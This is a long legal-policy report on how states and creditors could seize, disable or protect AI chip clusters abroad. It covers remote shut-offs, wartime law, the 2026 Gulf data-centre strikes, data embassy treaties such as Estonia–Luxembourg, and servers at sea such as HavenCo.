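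No state is publicly known to have seized AI chips inside a data centre in another country, either with its own officers or through the host country's. But local police seize ordinary servers to help foreign investigators. In May 2024, police forces in Europe and North America took down more than 100 servers that criminals were using to spread malware. So the procedure exists, and an AI cluster would differ mainly in its price and the political attention it attracted.

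### Making machines useless from afar

In spring 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of John Deere machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and sent some of it to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely, but they could still have sold the machines for parts. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, reportedly told Dutch officials in 2024 that it could disable its most advanced machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Those machines would also probably stop working well without maintenance by ASML's engineers.

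An AI chip depends less on its maker. If Nvidia withdrew support from the Johor cluster, the installed drivers would keep working, but the owner would lose security fixes, new software and replacement parts, and might lose the right to use some paid software. The cluster would decline gradually. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, 2,000 chips would have about 180 such faults a year. A restart would fix many of them, so the owner could keep using a shrinking cluster for years, though probably not at the frontier.

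The US cloud firm operating the servers could do far more damage within hours. It could switch machines off from another continent through the small management computers on their boards, revoke accounts and delete encryption keys. People in the building could wipe the servers and set them up again, but they would need to get past any firmware passwords and reconfigure the network. The tenant could sue over the lost service, and the servers' owner could also sue if the lockout damaged them.

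Nvidia's AI chips have no publicly known remote shut-off, and Nvidia denies that one exists. Building one would be technically plausible because the chips run only firmware signed by Nvidia, and a future firmware version could require a valid licence before the chip worked at full speed. Intel has already sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Researchers at CNAS proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need periodically renewed permission from a regulator, and Representative Foster's planned bill is similar. Owners of chips already in Johor could avoid such a system by refusing the update.

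The main objection to such a switch is the security risk. Anyone who stole the signing key could shut down chips in hospitals and banks around the world, or let a smuggler's chips run indefinitely. Foreign buyers would also have to trust that Washington would never use the switch in a trade dispute. Supporters can reply that makers could limit the switch to the largest clusters and split the key between several parties. These measures would reduce the danger from one corrupt employee but would not reassure a buyer who distrusted the US government.

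A government that broke into a cluster abroad would be on weaker legal ground than one that ordered the operator to act. If American officials disabled servers in Johor over the internet, Malaysia could call it enforcement on its territory without its consent. Most governments that have published a view think that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, especially if it causes lasting loss of function. Britain has doubted that a separate rule against violating sovereignty exists. Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act also makes unauthorised changes to a computer an offence, even when the person acts from abroad.

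### What war changes

A government at war can requisition equipment on its own territory, usually for payment, and foreign ownership gives limited protection. An old rule called angary lets it take neutral property there if it needs the property and pays for it. In March 1918 the United States took 87 Dutch ships from its ports on this basis. It had also requisitioned ships that Norwegian customers had ordered from American yards, and in 1922 an arbitral tribunal awarded Norway about $12 million for them. A wartime government that diverted AI servers on order for a foreign cloud would face a similar claim for compensation.

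An occupying army must follow the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid it to confiscate private property. It may requisition goods it needs, in return for cash or a receipt, and it may seize the enemy state's movable property if that is useful for military operations. Article 53 also lets it take privately owned equipment for transmitting news or transporting people and goods, as well as munitions, but it must return them and settle compensation when peace is made. Telephone exchanges are clearly covered. The wording fits a cluster that trains AI models poorly, but an occupier could argue that chips that process targeting data are munitions. Neutral companies with property in the occupied area generally have the same protection as local ones.

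Whether a data centre can lawfully be attacked does not depend on who owns it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but both conditions are widely accepted as customary law. A commercial data centre can therefore become a lawful target if an army is one of its tenants. The attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage it expects.

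### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

That law had its first large test on commercial clouds in March 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close by damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Its Emirati region has three groups of data centres, designed so that customers' services can keep running if one group fails. The strikes impaired two. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing app reported disruption, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Later that month, it reported that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again.

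Iran's Fars news agency linked the attack in Bahrain to the role of such sites in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The argument has some basis, since Amazon is a major supplier to the US armed forces and a building's legal status depends on how it is used. But the test applies to each object attacked, so a general link between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, and Iran published no evidence that these buildings were serving military operations when it struck them. US defence contract rules normally require cloud providers to keep military data in the United States unless an official authorises another location, which makes it less likely that much of it was in Dubai or Bahrain.

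How easily cloud customers can move their work also affects the legal assessment. If a military customer can switch to servers in another country within minutes, destroying one building gives the attacker little advantage. Civilian customers with backups abroad also suffer less, but many had no backups abroad, and a strike that stops payments and banking apps for days can do serious harm. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful, though classified information about the workloads could change that.

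Iran also needed a justification for using any force on the territory of the Emirates and Bahrain, and it pointed to the US bases there. The UN Security Council condemned its attacks on Gulf states that March. Amazon has little prospect of recovering its losses from Iran, since state immunity obstructs most lawsuits. Property insurance commonly excludes war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission eventually paid $52.4 billion to people, companies and governments that Iraq had harmed. It could do so because the Security Council took the money from Iraq's oil revenue.

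### Who could take the Johor chips

Only Malaysia could lawfully send people to remove the 2,000 B200s on its own authority. It would need either an offence under Malaysian law, such as an attempted export without a permit, or a law allowing it to acquire the machines. If it acquired them under such a law, its constitution would require adequate compensation. The Singapore company that owns the servers could also bring a treaty claim under either the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' investment agreement or the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement to which Malaysia and Singapore both belong. The company's Japanese parent could also use the CPTPP. The US operator would be worse off, because it does not own the chips and the United States has no investment treaty with Malaysia allowing it to go to arbitration.

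Singapore could take control of the company that owns the servers, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia, and have the company's new directors order the servers moved to Singapore. But the chips are American, so moving them out of Johor would require a Malaysian export permit. The United States could make the operator lock the tenant out the same day. It could also ask Malaysia to carry out a forfeiture order, which might take months. China has legal claims over the tenant's parent but no obvious way to obtain chips that belong to a Singapore company.

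Private creditors might seize the hardware before any of these governments do. If an Entity List designation drove the tenants away and the rent stopped, the building's owner could ask a Malaysian court to have goods on the premises seized and sold to cover the unpaid rent. A bank with a security interest in the servers could try to take them if the servers' owner missed a loan payment. Either creditor's claim could end in a sale within Malaysia, and BIS would have to start again with a new owner.

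## Protecting a state's own machines on foreign soil

A government that keeps its own servers abroad faces the same creditors, police and customs officers as a company, but has more legal protection. Suppose Singapore's government, short of land and electricity at home, buys the 2,000 B200s in Johor to run AI services for its ministries. It wants Malaysian officials to stay out of the server hall and Malaysian courts not to interfere with the machines. General international law would give it some of this protection, but it would need an agreement with Malaysia for the rest.

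### Why a server hall is not an embassy

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes the premises of a diplomatic mission inviolable. The host state's officials may not enter without the head of mission's consent, or search or seize anything inside, and the host must protect the building against intruders. Computers inside an embassy have the same protection. Austria's 2024 statement on cyber law, which CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law* reproduces, adds that the host may not access them remotely either. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.)

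Singapore could therefore put a few racks in its High Commission in Kuala Lumpur and keep the Malaysian police away from them. A four-megawatt hall in Johor would probably not be protected. The Convention covers buildings used "for the purposes of the mission", which include representing the state's government, negotiating and reporting home. Running a chatbot for the tax office in Singapore is not one of those purposes. A state also needs the host's express consent to open mission offices outside the city where the mission is.

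In September 2011, French investigators looking into the wealth of the son of Equatorial Guinea's president seized luxury cars at a mansion on the Avenue Foch in Paris. A few days later, Equatorial Guinea's embassy told France that the building belonged to its mission, and France objected. In 2020 the International Court of Justice held that a building does not become diplomatic premises if the host state objects in good time and its objection is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Malaysia could object in the same way if another state claimed a server hall there as diplomatic premises.

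The Convention's rule on archives seems more useful, but only for a mission's own documents, which are inviolable "wherever they may be". It does not cover a health ministry's database. The rule also protects information, not computing power, so it might not stop a creditor from taking chips that held no files.

When somebody else stores a state's documents, the state has to keep control of them for them to stay protected. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) discusses a definition under which an organisation has control if it can access, change, delete or transfer the data, even if a cloud company can too. Under that definition, a government's files on a shared cloud could remain protected even though the servers were not. Raab-Gray and Marelli are lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which benefits from a broad reading, but they cite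 UN and state practice to support it.

### When renting out chips costs a state its immunity

State immunity protects a foreign state's property from a host's courts even when it has no connection to an embassy. Creditors can generally seize such property only if the state has consented or uses it commercially. A 2004 UN convention, which is not yet in force, contains this rule and gives extra protection to some property, including military equipment. Malaysia's highest court accepted the restrictive approach, which denies states immunity for commercial acts, in 1990, and China adopted a commercial exception in a law that took effect in 2024.

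Protection depends on how the state uses the property, and an AI cluster can easily have two uses. Suppose Singapore's ministries need only 1,500 of the chips and the government rents the other 500 to companies. Courts have dealt with a similar problem with embassy bank accounts, which pay for both official business and ordinary purchases. In *Alcom v Republic of Colombia* (1984), Britain's House of Lords refused to let a creditor take money from such an account because the creditor had not shown that Colombia had set it aside for commercial payments, with only trivial exceptions. In the US, a federal judge in Washington let a creditor attach Tanzania's mixed account in 1980, but another judge of the same court protected Liberia's in 1987.

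If Singapore's software can send any job to any chip, the cluster resembles a mixed account, and a court that followed *Alcom* would probably protect all of it from creditors. If Singapore sets aside 500 numbered chips for paying customers, a creditor could ask for those chips. In 2016 an English judge treated a Nigerian-owned building in London as commercial property because Nigeria had let it to a private company, even though the company used it to process visa applications. A cluster that mainly serves ministries and sells its spare hours would probably keep its immunity, but one that mainly sells capacity would probably lose it, even if a ministry were among its customers.

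Protection also depends on who owns the chips. If they belong to a separate company, as they would with the Saudi firm Humain, they are usually not state property, even if the state owns all of the company's shares.

Immunity of this kind was designed for lawsuits and debts. Whether it also stops customs officers or police from searching a state-owned data hall in a criminal investigation is less clear. The International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction to decide that question in the case of the mansion in Paris. Immunity also does not oblige the host to supply electricity or protect the site, so a state that wants those things has to negotiate for them.

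### The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

Estonia was the first state to do so. It runs much of its government online and has no paper backup for some of its records, and in 2007 a wave of cyber-attacks knocked out government, bank and newspaper websites. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) says an early joint project found that running selected government services in a commercial cloud was feasible and largely consistent with Estonian law. But Euronews (2019) reports that a 2014 trial with Microsoft did not give Estonia as much control as it wanted. Estonia instead put its own servers in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government, and in 2019 it was paying €200,000 to €300,000 a year for this.

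The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that brought it before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text. According to the preamble, the agreement is "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention, but the Convention is not a sufficient legal framework for hosting data. Estonia's protections therefore depend entirely on the agreement's ten articles.

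Article 1 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg defines the premises as a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data, systems and equipment. It defines the equipment as assets that Estonia owns and that both sides' technical authorities have agreed on. Leased chips might therefore fall outside the agreement, which matters for AI because many users rent their hardware or borrow against it. Article 2 requires Luxembourg to provide the space in full working condition and to let Estonia's representative in.

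Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg may not search or requisition them, and creditors may not attach them. No Luxembourg official, whether from the police, the army, the courts or the administration, may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. The agreement presumes that approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and requires immediate action.

Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the premises from intrusion and damage to the same standard as it protects itself. In its memorandum to parliament, the government interprets this as NATO's standards for physical security. Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from "every form of legal process". It makes no exception for commercial use, so it goes further than the general law of state immunity.

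Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores at the site as Estonian state archives, which removes any doubt that ordinary government records qualify. Estonia may use any encryption and send official communications by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict its traffic. If communications fail, the site gets the same priority as an embassy.

Under Article 7, Estonia may not use the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose. It could probably run an AI model on its own records there, since the agreement covers information systems as well as stored data. Renting spare processors to companies would be much harder to justify.

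Under Article 8, disputes that the governments cannot settle go to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one within two months, and those two choose a president who is not a national of either country. If the appointments are still incomplete after three months, either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them. The arbitrators' decision is final. This process is reasonable for disputes about what the agreement means, but it would be far too slow if somebody cut the power.

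Either side can end the agreement under Article 10, but termination takes 24 months. Luxembourg must then hand the equipment and archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot tell who that is, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. The clause could help an Estonian government in exile if an occupier installed a rival government in Tallinn.

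### The land stays Luxembourg's

The data centre covered by Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg is on Luxembourg's territory, and Luxembourg's tax rules apply there, according to the parliamentary committee's report in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). Luxembourg's memorandum explains that the centre is not an embassy in law or diplomacy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Parliament approved the agreement on that understanding, by 58 votes to 2. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, was therefore wrong about the territory when he told Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

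If one technician assaulted another in the server hall, the crime would take place in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's courts could try the attacker, although the police would need Estonia's approval to collect evidence inside. The agreement gives no immunity to individuals. Estonia has a strong right to keep officials out, but the hall is not Estonian territory, so Estonia may not send its own police there to make arrests.

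Sikkut had a better case on jurisdiction. Estonia decides who may enter, who may read the data and what the systems do. Luxembourg has, for most purposes, given up the power to enforce its law inside the hall, though under Article 8 international, EU and Luxembourg law still govern the agreement.

### What the agreement leaves open

An agreement between two states does not bind a third. Austria made this point about data embassies in a 2024 statement, adding that a cyber operation that destroyed government data in one might violate the sovereignty of both the host and the state that owns the data. Copying the data without damaging it would be harder to challenge on that ground. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of cyber law, reports that its experts disagreed on whether all states, or only the host, must respect diplomatic archives stored on private servers.

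Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham has looked for third states' duties in diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she regards the Estonian agreement as a treaty regime of its own kind that gives the data centre diplomatic status. Luxembourg's memorandum is narrower, granting the site privileges similar to those of a diplomatic mission without recognising it as a mission. The difference could matter to a third state. If the centre has diplomatic status only because two governments agreed to it, it is hard to see why Russia or the United States would owe it the duties they owe to a real embassy.

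The people who maintain the machines are another weak point. A Luxembourg court could not order police into the hall, but the agreement would not stop it from questioning a supplier's engineer about what he had seen there.

Luxembourg's 2022 agreement with the ICRC deals with several of these problems. It borrows definitions and clauses from the Estonian text but also covers space that the ICRC rents from a commercial data centre and equipment it uses but does not own, such as virtual machines. Luxembourg may not interfere "by cyber means" or intercept data in transit. A narrow immunity protects supplier staff from having to disclose what they learned while working for the ICRC. If Luxembourg negotiates an agreement with another state on sharing criminal evidence, it must make clear that the agreement does not cover ICRC data.

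That last clause only partly addresses the US CLOUD Act. Luxembourg can exclude the ICRC's data from its own treaties, but it cannot stop a US judge from sending an order to a US provider. Raab-Gray and Marelli point out that the order may also forbid the provider to tell its customer, in which case the ICRC would not know it had anything to protest.

### Monaco, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Monaco followed Estonia to Luxembourg, where it launched its own e-embassy in July 2021. The Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes the same combination of a friendly host and guaranteed immunity. The arrangement suits Monaco because the country covers only two square kilometres and cannot put a backup site far from its main one within its borders. Unlike Estonia, Monaco belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, so it has fewer other legal ties to its host and depends more on the agreement.

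Bahrain took a different approach in 2018, with a decree on cloud services for foreign customers. It lets the government designate foreign states whose law and courts then govern the content that customers from those states keep in Bahrain. The aim was to attract cloud business, and the customer can be a private company. (In March 2026 the decree was no help to customers of Amazon's Bahrain region when the Gulf strikes disrupted it.)

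Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 combines the two approaches. It offers three kinds of "hub", and each can be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. The table draws on Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

| Hub | Who runs it | Legal basis | Governing law | Immunity |
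|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use only | Agreement between the two states | The foreign government's | For staff, premises, communications, data and technology, as agreed |
| Extended | An operator whose compliance a foreign government guarantees | Agreement between the two states | The foreign government's | Unclear |
| Virtual | A Saudi-registered provider with official approval | Designation of a foreign state | That of the customer's home state | None |

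The virtual hub is the most unusual, because Saudi Arabia would consent in advance to foreign courts' orders about data on its soil. If Germany were the designated state, German courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over a German customer's files in Riyadh. O'Connell explains in *KSA* that such courts could order a provider to produce, disclose or preserve the files, and CMS expects Saudi authorities to help enforce the orders. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, a host that accepts this "must be prepared to permit intrusion into its sovereignty". But the rule covers customers' content, not the provider's hardware, so the draft would not let a German court confiscate the chips.

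A host state's grant of "exclusive" jurisdiction also does not bind other countries. Saudi Arabia can promise that its own courts will leave the German files alone, but if the provider had an American parent company, a US court could still order the parent to produce them.

The Saudi government would keep several ways to intervene. In a virtual hub, it could act if it reasonably believed the content might harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* reports that officials could enter a hub in an emergency, including a cybersecurity threat. Estonia's agreement presumes consent to entry only when there is a danger to safety, such as a fire, and a cybersecurity threat is much easier to allege. The Saudi cabinet could also end an arrangement if the two countries broke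 off diplomatic relations, or to protect national security or sovereignty.

The law would then normally protect the hub for another 120 days, compared with Estonia's 24 months. A government could copy a database in 120 days, but to move 2,000 chips it would have to find another building with four megawatts of power, obtain export permits and ship the servers, all during a dispute with its host.

Saudi Arabia's draft law would take effect 60 days after publication, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, but the country apparently has not adopted it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* records that the draft had not become law, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft in late August 2026.

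Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that some analysts and industry insiders saw the law as a way for Saudi Arabia to obtain AI chips that US export controls kept out. The legal argument for that is weak, because embassy-like status would decide which country's courts controlled the data, while the US licence requirement applies to the chips wherever they are. The status could still help politically if Washington trusted a hub under an ally's control more than an ordinary Saudi data centre.

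Other plans are less advanced. India has offered foreign governments space for data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat, and Singapore has looked into using it. India has also explored placing its own data embassy in the United Arab Emirates. In February 2025 France and the Emirates declared that they wanted "virtual data embassies" for AI and cloud systems in both countries. ECLAC's *Data embassies* (2025) studies the model for Latin America and the Caribbean. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) suggests that spreading state data across borders might free states from having to choose between keeping data at home and keeping it available.

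### Two older models

International organisations have no territory of their own, so for decades they have protected their computers in host countries. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), headquartered in Reading, England, needed a larger site for its supercomputers and chose Bologna. It signed an agreement with Italy in June 2017 and has run its forecasts from there since October 2022. Its premises and archives are inviolable. Since February 2025 it has issued forecasts from an AI model alongside its traditional ones, so it is probably the closest precedent for a large protected computing centre that runs AI.

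ECMWF's immunities come from a treaty that binds all its member states, so most of Europe has to respect them, not just Italy. That is an advantage over a deal between two states, but the immunities cover only the centre's official activities. If several governments created an organisation to own a shared AI cluster, they would have to specify in its founding treaty whether its official activities included renting chips to companies.

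Leased military bases, such as the American one at Guantánamo Bay, give the tenant state far more control. The US government argued that foreign prisoners there could not ask a US court to review their detention because the base was outside US sovereign territory. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. It accepted that Cuba was the legal sovereign but found that the United States had complete and indefinite control of the base in practice. The Court held that the government could not use a lease to "switch the Constitution on or off at will".

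The judgment does not treat every leased site as American territory. The Court also considered the prisoners' status and the practical obstacles to a hearing, and in 2010 a federal appeals court refused the same right to prisoners at Bagram, an airfield that the United States leased in Afghanistan. Although *Boumediene* concerned imprisonment, it suggests that a government with total control of a site abroad may find its own courts applying its own constitution there. A ministry that moved an AI cluster to such a base to escape privacy law at home would be taking that risk.

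Few hosts would agree to a lease like the one for Guantánamo Bay, which has no end date and which Cuba has objected to since the revolution of 1959. The lease is also a poor model for selling compute, because the two countries agreed in 1903 to ban commercial enterprises on the base, although it has had a McDonald's since 1986. Modern hosts usually keep the power to end a base agreement. In July 2005 Uzbekistan gave the United States 180 days to leave an airbase used for the war in Afghanistan, and the last American aircraft left that November.

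### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

All these arrangements restrict the host, but other parties can also interfere with a data centre. In Internet Policy Review, Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru argues that data embassies risk presenting dependence as sovereignty. Estonia had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, and Saudi Arabia's plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. A country could therefore escape its host's jurisdiction and still depend on American chips, cloud platforms and software.

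The charge is weaker against Estonia than Nighat suggests. Estonia tried Microsoft's cloud and decided against it. e-Estonia, the country's digital showcase, lists the Swedish firms Ericsson and Telia and the Estonian firms Cybernetica and OpenNode among the partners for the government cloud. More importantly, the state owns the servers in Luxembourg and controls access to them. If Dell stopped supporting them, they would continue to store the land register while Estonia looked for replacements.

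A defender of data embassies can also reply that they were meant to protect data, not to solve the supply problem. Estonia feared losing its data in an attack or an invasion, and a protected copy in another country reduces that danger regardless of who made the disks.

That reply is much less convincing for AI, because a cluster needs a steady supply of parts and software, and its chips lose their value within a few years. *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026) accepts the point, although it strongly favours such projects. It distinguishes backup copies from "capability", meaning access to computing power that a state could not build at home, and warns that a host's legal guarantees may not cover a provider's refusal of access, an embargo or a decision to allocate the compute to someone else. The warning is more credible because it runs against the institute's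 own interest, since much of its funding has come from the founder of Oracle, which sells governments this kind of cloud.

### What an agreement for an AI cluster would need

Singapore and Malaysia could copy most of the Estonian articles for the hall in Johor, but they would have to add a good deal, most obviously on power. Running at its full load of four megawatts, the hall would use about 35,000 megawatt-hours a year. At €100 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost €3.5 million, more than ten times the rent Estonia was paying. The Estonian agreement provides for premises in working condition and priority for communications in a crisis, but neither provision would clearly stop a host from rationing electricity.

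Spare parts would cross the border often. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of this size would have an unexpected interruption about once a day, and faulty chips or memory would cause about half of them. The Estonian text lets couriers carry "official communications", a term that fits circuit boards poorly. Broken chips returned to Singapore would need a Malaysian export permit, and new chips would need an American licence.

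| Subject | What the Estonian agreement provides | What an AI cluster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hosting Estonian data and systems | Express permission to train and run models, and a rule on renting out capacity |
| Hardware | Protects equipment that Estonia owns | The same protection for leased chips, and a waiver of lenders' rights to enter |
| Power and cooling | Premises in working condition | A guaranteed number of megawatts, water for cooling, and priority in shortages |
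| Spare parts | Couriers for official communications | Fast, duty-free entry for parts, and standing permits to take chips out |
| Export licences | Nothing | The host's help with applications, and a plan for what happens if the supplier's government refuses |
| Remote users | Free and confidential official communications | A ban on remote interference by the host, protected network links, and records of any outside users |
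| Supplier staff | No immunity for individuals | Narrow immunity for what they learn on site |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators, who may take months to appoint | An emergency arbitrator who can order the power back on within days |
| Leaving | 24 months' notice | At least as long, with power and export permits until the last server has gone |

Malaysia can grant only some of this. It cannot promise that BIS will license new chips or that Nvidia will keep sending updates, so Singapore would need separate contracts with its suppliers and a stock of parts. The suppliers would also have to know whose cluster it was. Lawyers at Baker Botts warn in Bloomberg Law that sanctions and export rules become harder to follow when it is unclear which country a data embassy belongs to.

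The 500 rented chips would be best kept in a separate room without immunity. Malaysia has no reason to extend a foreign government's privileges to private companies, and Singapore would avoid giving creditors an argument that the whole hall was commercial. Singapore would also have to monitor who rented the chips, because renting about 333 B200s to customers with a Chinese parent company would reach the limit in the US rental rule.

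The inspection clause would probably be the hardest to agree on, because the more firmly Malaysia promises to keep its officers out, the less able it is to tell Washington that the chips are still there. The agreement could let Singapore admit named inspectors, perhaps Malaysians accompanied by a BIS officer, to check serial numbers electronically without seeing the ministries' data. Singapore would have reason to accept, because BIS is unlikely to keep licensing replacement chips for a hall that nobody may inspect.

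## Placing hardware at sea or in orbit under a flag or registry

Even a generous data embassy agreement would leave Singapore's servers dependent on Malaysia for land, power and permission to bring in parts. To avoid a host state, an owner could put the chips on a ship or a satellite. No state has territory on the high seas or in outer space, so jurisdiction there depends mainly on the ship's flag or the satellite's registration.

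### Ports and coastal waters

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets out what a coastal state may do at each distance from its shore. A foreign ship in port is inside the host state's territory, which is why Fijian police could board the Amadea. Local police, customs officers and courts can act on board much as they could in a warehouse.

The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it, but they must pass continuously and quickly, stopping only in distress, to help others or as part of ordinary navigation. A barge that anchored five miles off Johor to rent out chips would not be passing through, so Malaysia could regulate it or order it to leave.

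A ship that really was passing through with servers on board would have more protection. Malaysia should not make an arrest over a crime committed during the passage unless the crime affects Malaysia, disturbs its peace or involves drugs, or the captain or the flag state's consul asks for help. Malaysian rules on the ship's equipment would have to follow accepted international standards, so Malaysia might not be able to require tracking devices in the servers. Creditors generally could not have the ship arrested for its owner's old debts, but they could if it stopped in the territorial sea or was leaving a Malaysian port.

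Up to 24 miles from its coast, a state may also act against breaches of its customs laws. Malaysia could stop a ship in that zone if it had loaded AI chips in Johor without an export permit.

### Why a platform is not a ship

A coastal state can claim an exclusive economic zone beyond its territorial sea, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Article 60 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands in that zone and over installations there that serve economic purposes. Renting out computing power is an economic purpose, so a data centre on fixed legs 100 miles off Malaysia would need Malaysia's permission and come under Malaysian law. Article 80 applies the same rule to the continental shelf, which can extend further out. A fixed platform has no flag, so its owner cannot choose another country's law by registering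 it there.

A ship in another state's exclusive economic zone keeps its flag state's protection. In September 2013 Russian officers boarded the Arctic Sunrise, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship whose crew had protested at an oil platform in Russia's zone. Russia had jurisdiction over the platform, but an arbitral tribunal held in 2015 that it had needed Dutch consent to board the ship. Russia eventually paid the Netherlands €2.7 million.

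People who build their own platforms have done worse. In April 2019 the Thai navy towed away a floating cabin about 14 miles off Phuket, where an American and his Thai partner had lived in what they believed were international waters.

A ship that stayed in one place for years, with a cable to the shore, would be a difficult case, because the convention defines neither "ship" nor "installation". The owner could cite the engine and registration as evidence that it is a ship. The coastal state would probably have the better argument, since the ship would be using the state's zone to do business, not to navigate. The state could also refuse to let the cable come ashore.

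### Flags on the high seas

On the high seas, a ship is normally subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. A foreign warship may board it without that state's consent only on narrow grounds, such as suspected piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or lack of nationality. These grounds do not include training a prohibited AI model. The broadcasting exception dates from the age of pirate radio and covers radio and television for the general public, so it would hardly apply to a server that answers customers' requests.

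States keep their power over their own companies even where another state has exclusive jurisdiction. If a US cloud firm ran servers on a Liberian-flagged ship, a US court could still order the firm to hand over records, but the US Coast Guard would normally need Liberia's consent to board.

Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but lets each state set its own conditions for registration. In a 1999 case about the tanker Saiga, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement is meant to make flag states control their ships effectively, and does not let other states reject a registration because the owner is foreign. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run "open registries", which accept foreign-owned ships, and together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage.

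*From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), an article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, finds that critics' long-standing fear that such registries could not control ships with distant owners has largely subsided. False registration is a separate problem, and a ship can lose its protection because of it. When US forces seized the oil tanker Skipper off Venezuela in December 2025, Guyana said the ship had been flying its flag falsely.

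A genuine open-registry flag may also protect a ship less than its owner expects. In 2004 Liberia and Panama signed agreements that let the United States board their ships if it suspects they are carrying weapons of mass destruction or related material. If Liberia does not answer a request within two hours, the United States may treat that as consent. States could sign a similar agreement for AI chips without changing the law of the sea.

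### HavenCo on Sealand

The best-known attempt to put servers beyond governments' reach at sea began in 2000, when American entrepreneurs launched HavenCo on Sealand. Sealand is a Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs the history from British government files, company documents and the founders' own accounts.

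HavenCo's legal theory was that foreign courts would have no power over data on Sealand, international law would protect Sealand as a state, and Sealand's own laws would stay permissive. The company banned spam, hacking and child pornography but welcomed gambling sites and businesses that wanted to keep their records away from subpoenas.

In 1968 a British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform was outside British waters, and Sealand's supporters relied on that decision. But in 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles, which put the platform inside British waters 13 years before HavenCo opened. Sealand's supporters also argued that other governments had recognised it in practice, for example by stamping its passports. In the blog post *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, Grimmelmann calls this "gotcha" recognition and notes that the governments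 generally denied having meant to recognise Sealand.

Britain never raided HavenCo, so no court fully tested the company's theory. Grimmelmann thinks Sealand survived mainly because the British defence ministry did not want to use violence against the people on it. HavenCo's founders had a fallback plan to accept British law and run an ordinary data centre.

HavenCo failed anyway. It had hoped for revenue of up to $65 million by the end of its third year, but it attracted only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and one founder, Ryan Lackey, estimated that its hosting cost about ten times as much as hosting on land. The fibre link to England was late, and the company providing service over it then went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at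 the time.

Companies that moved their data to Sealand still operated in other countries. A company with offices in the United States had to obey a US court order for its records even if it kept them on Sealand. Gambling firms needed a local company in each market to take payments, and once they had one, they usually rented servers there too.

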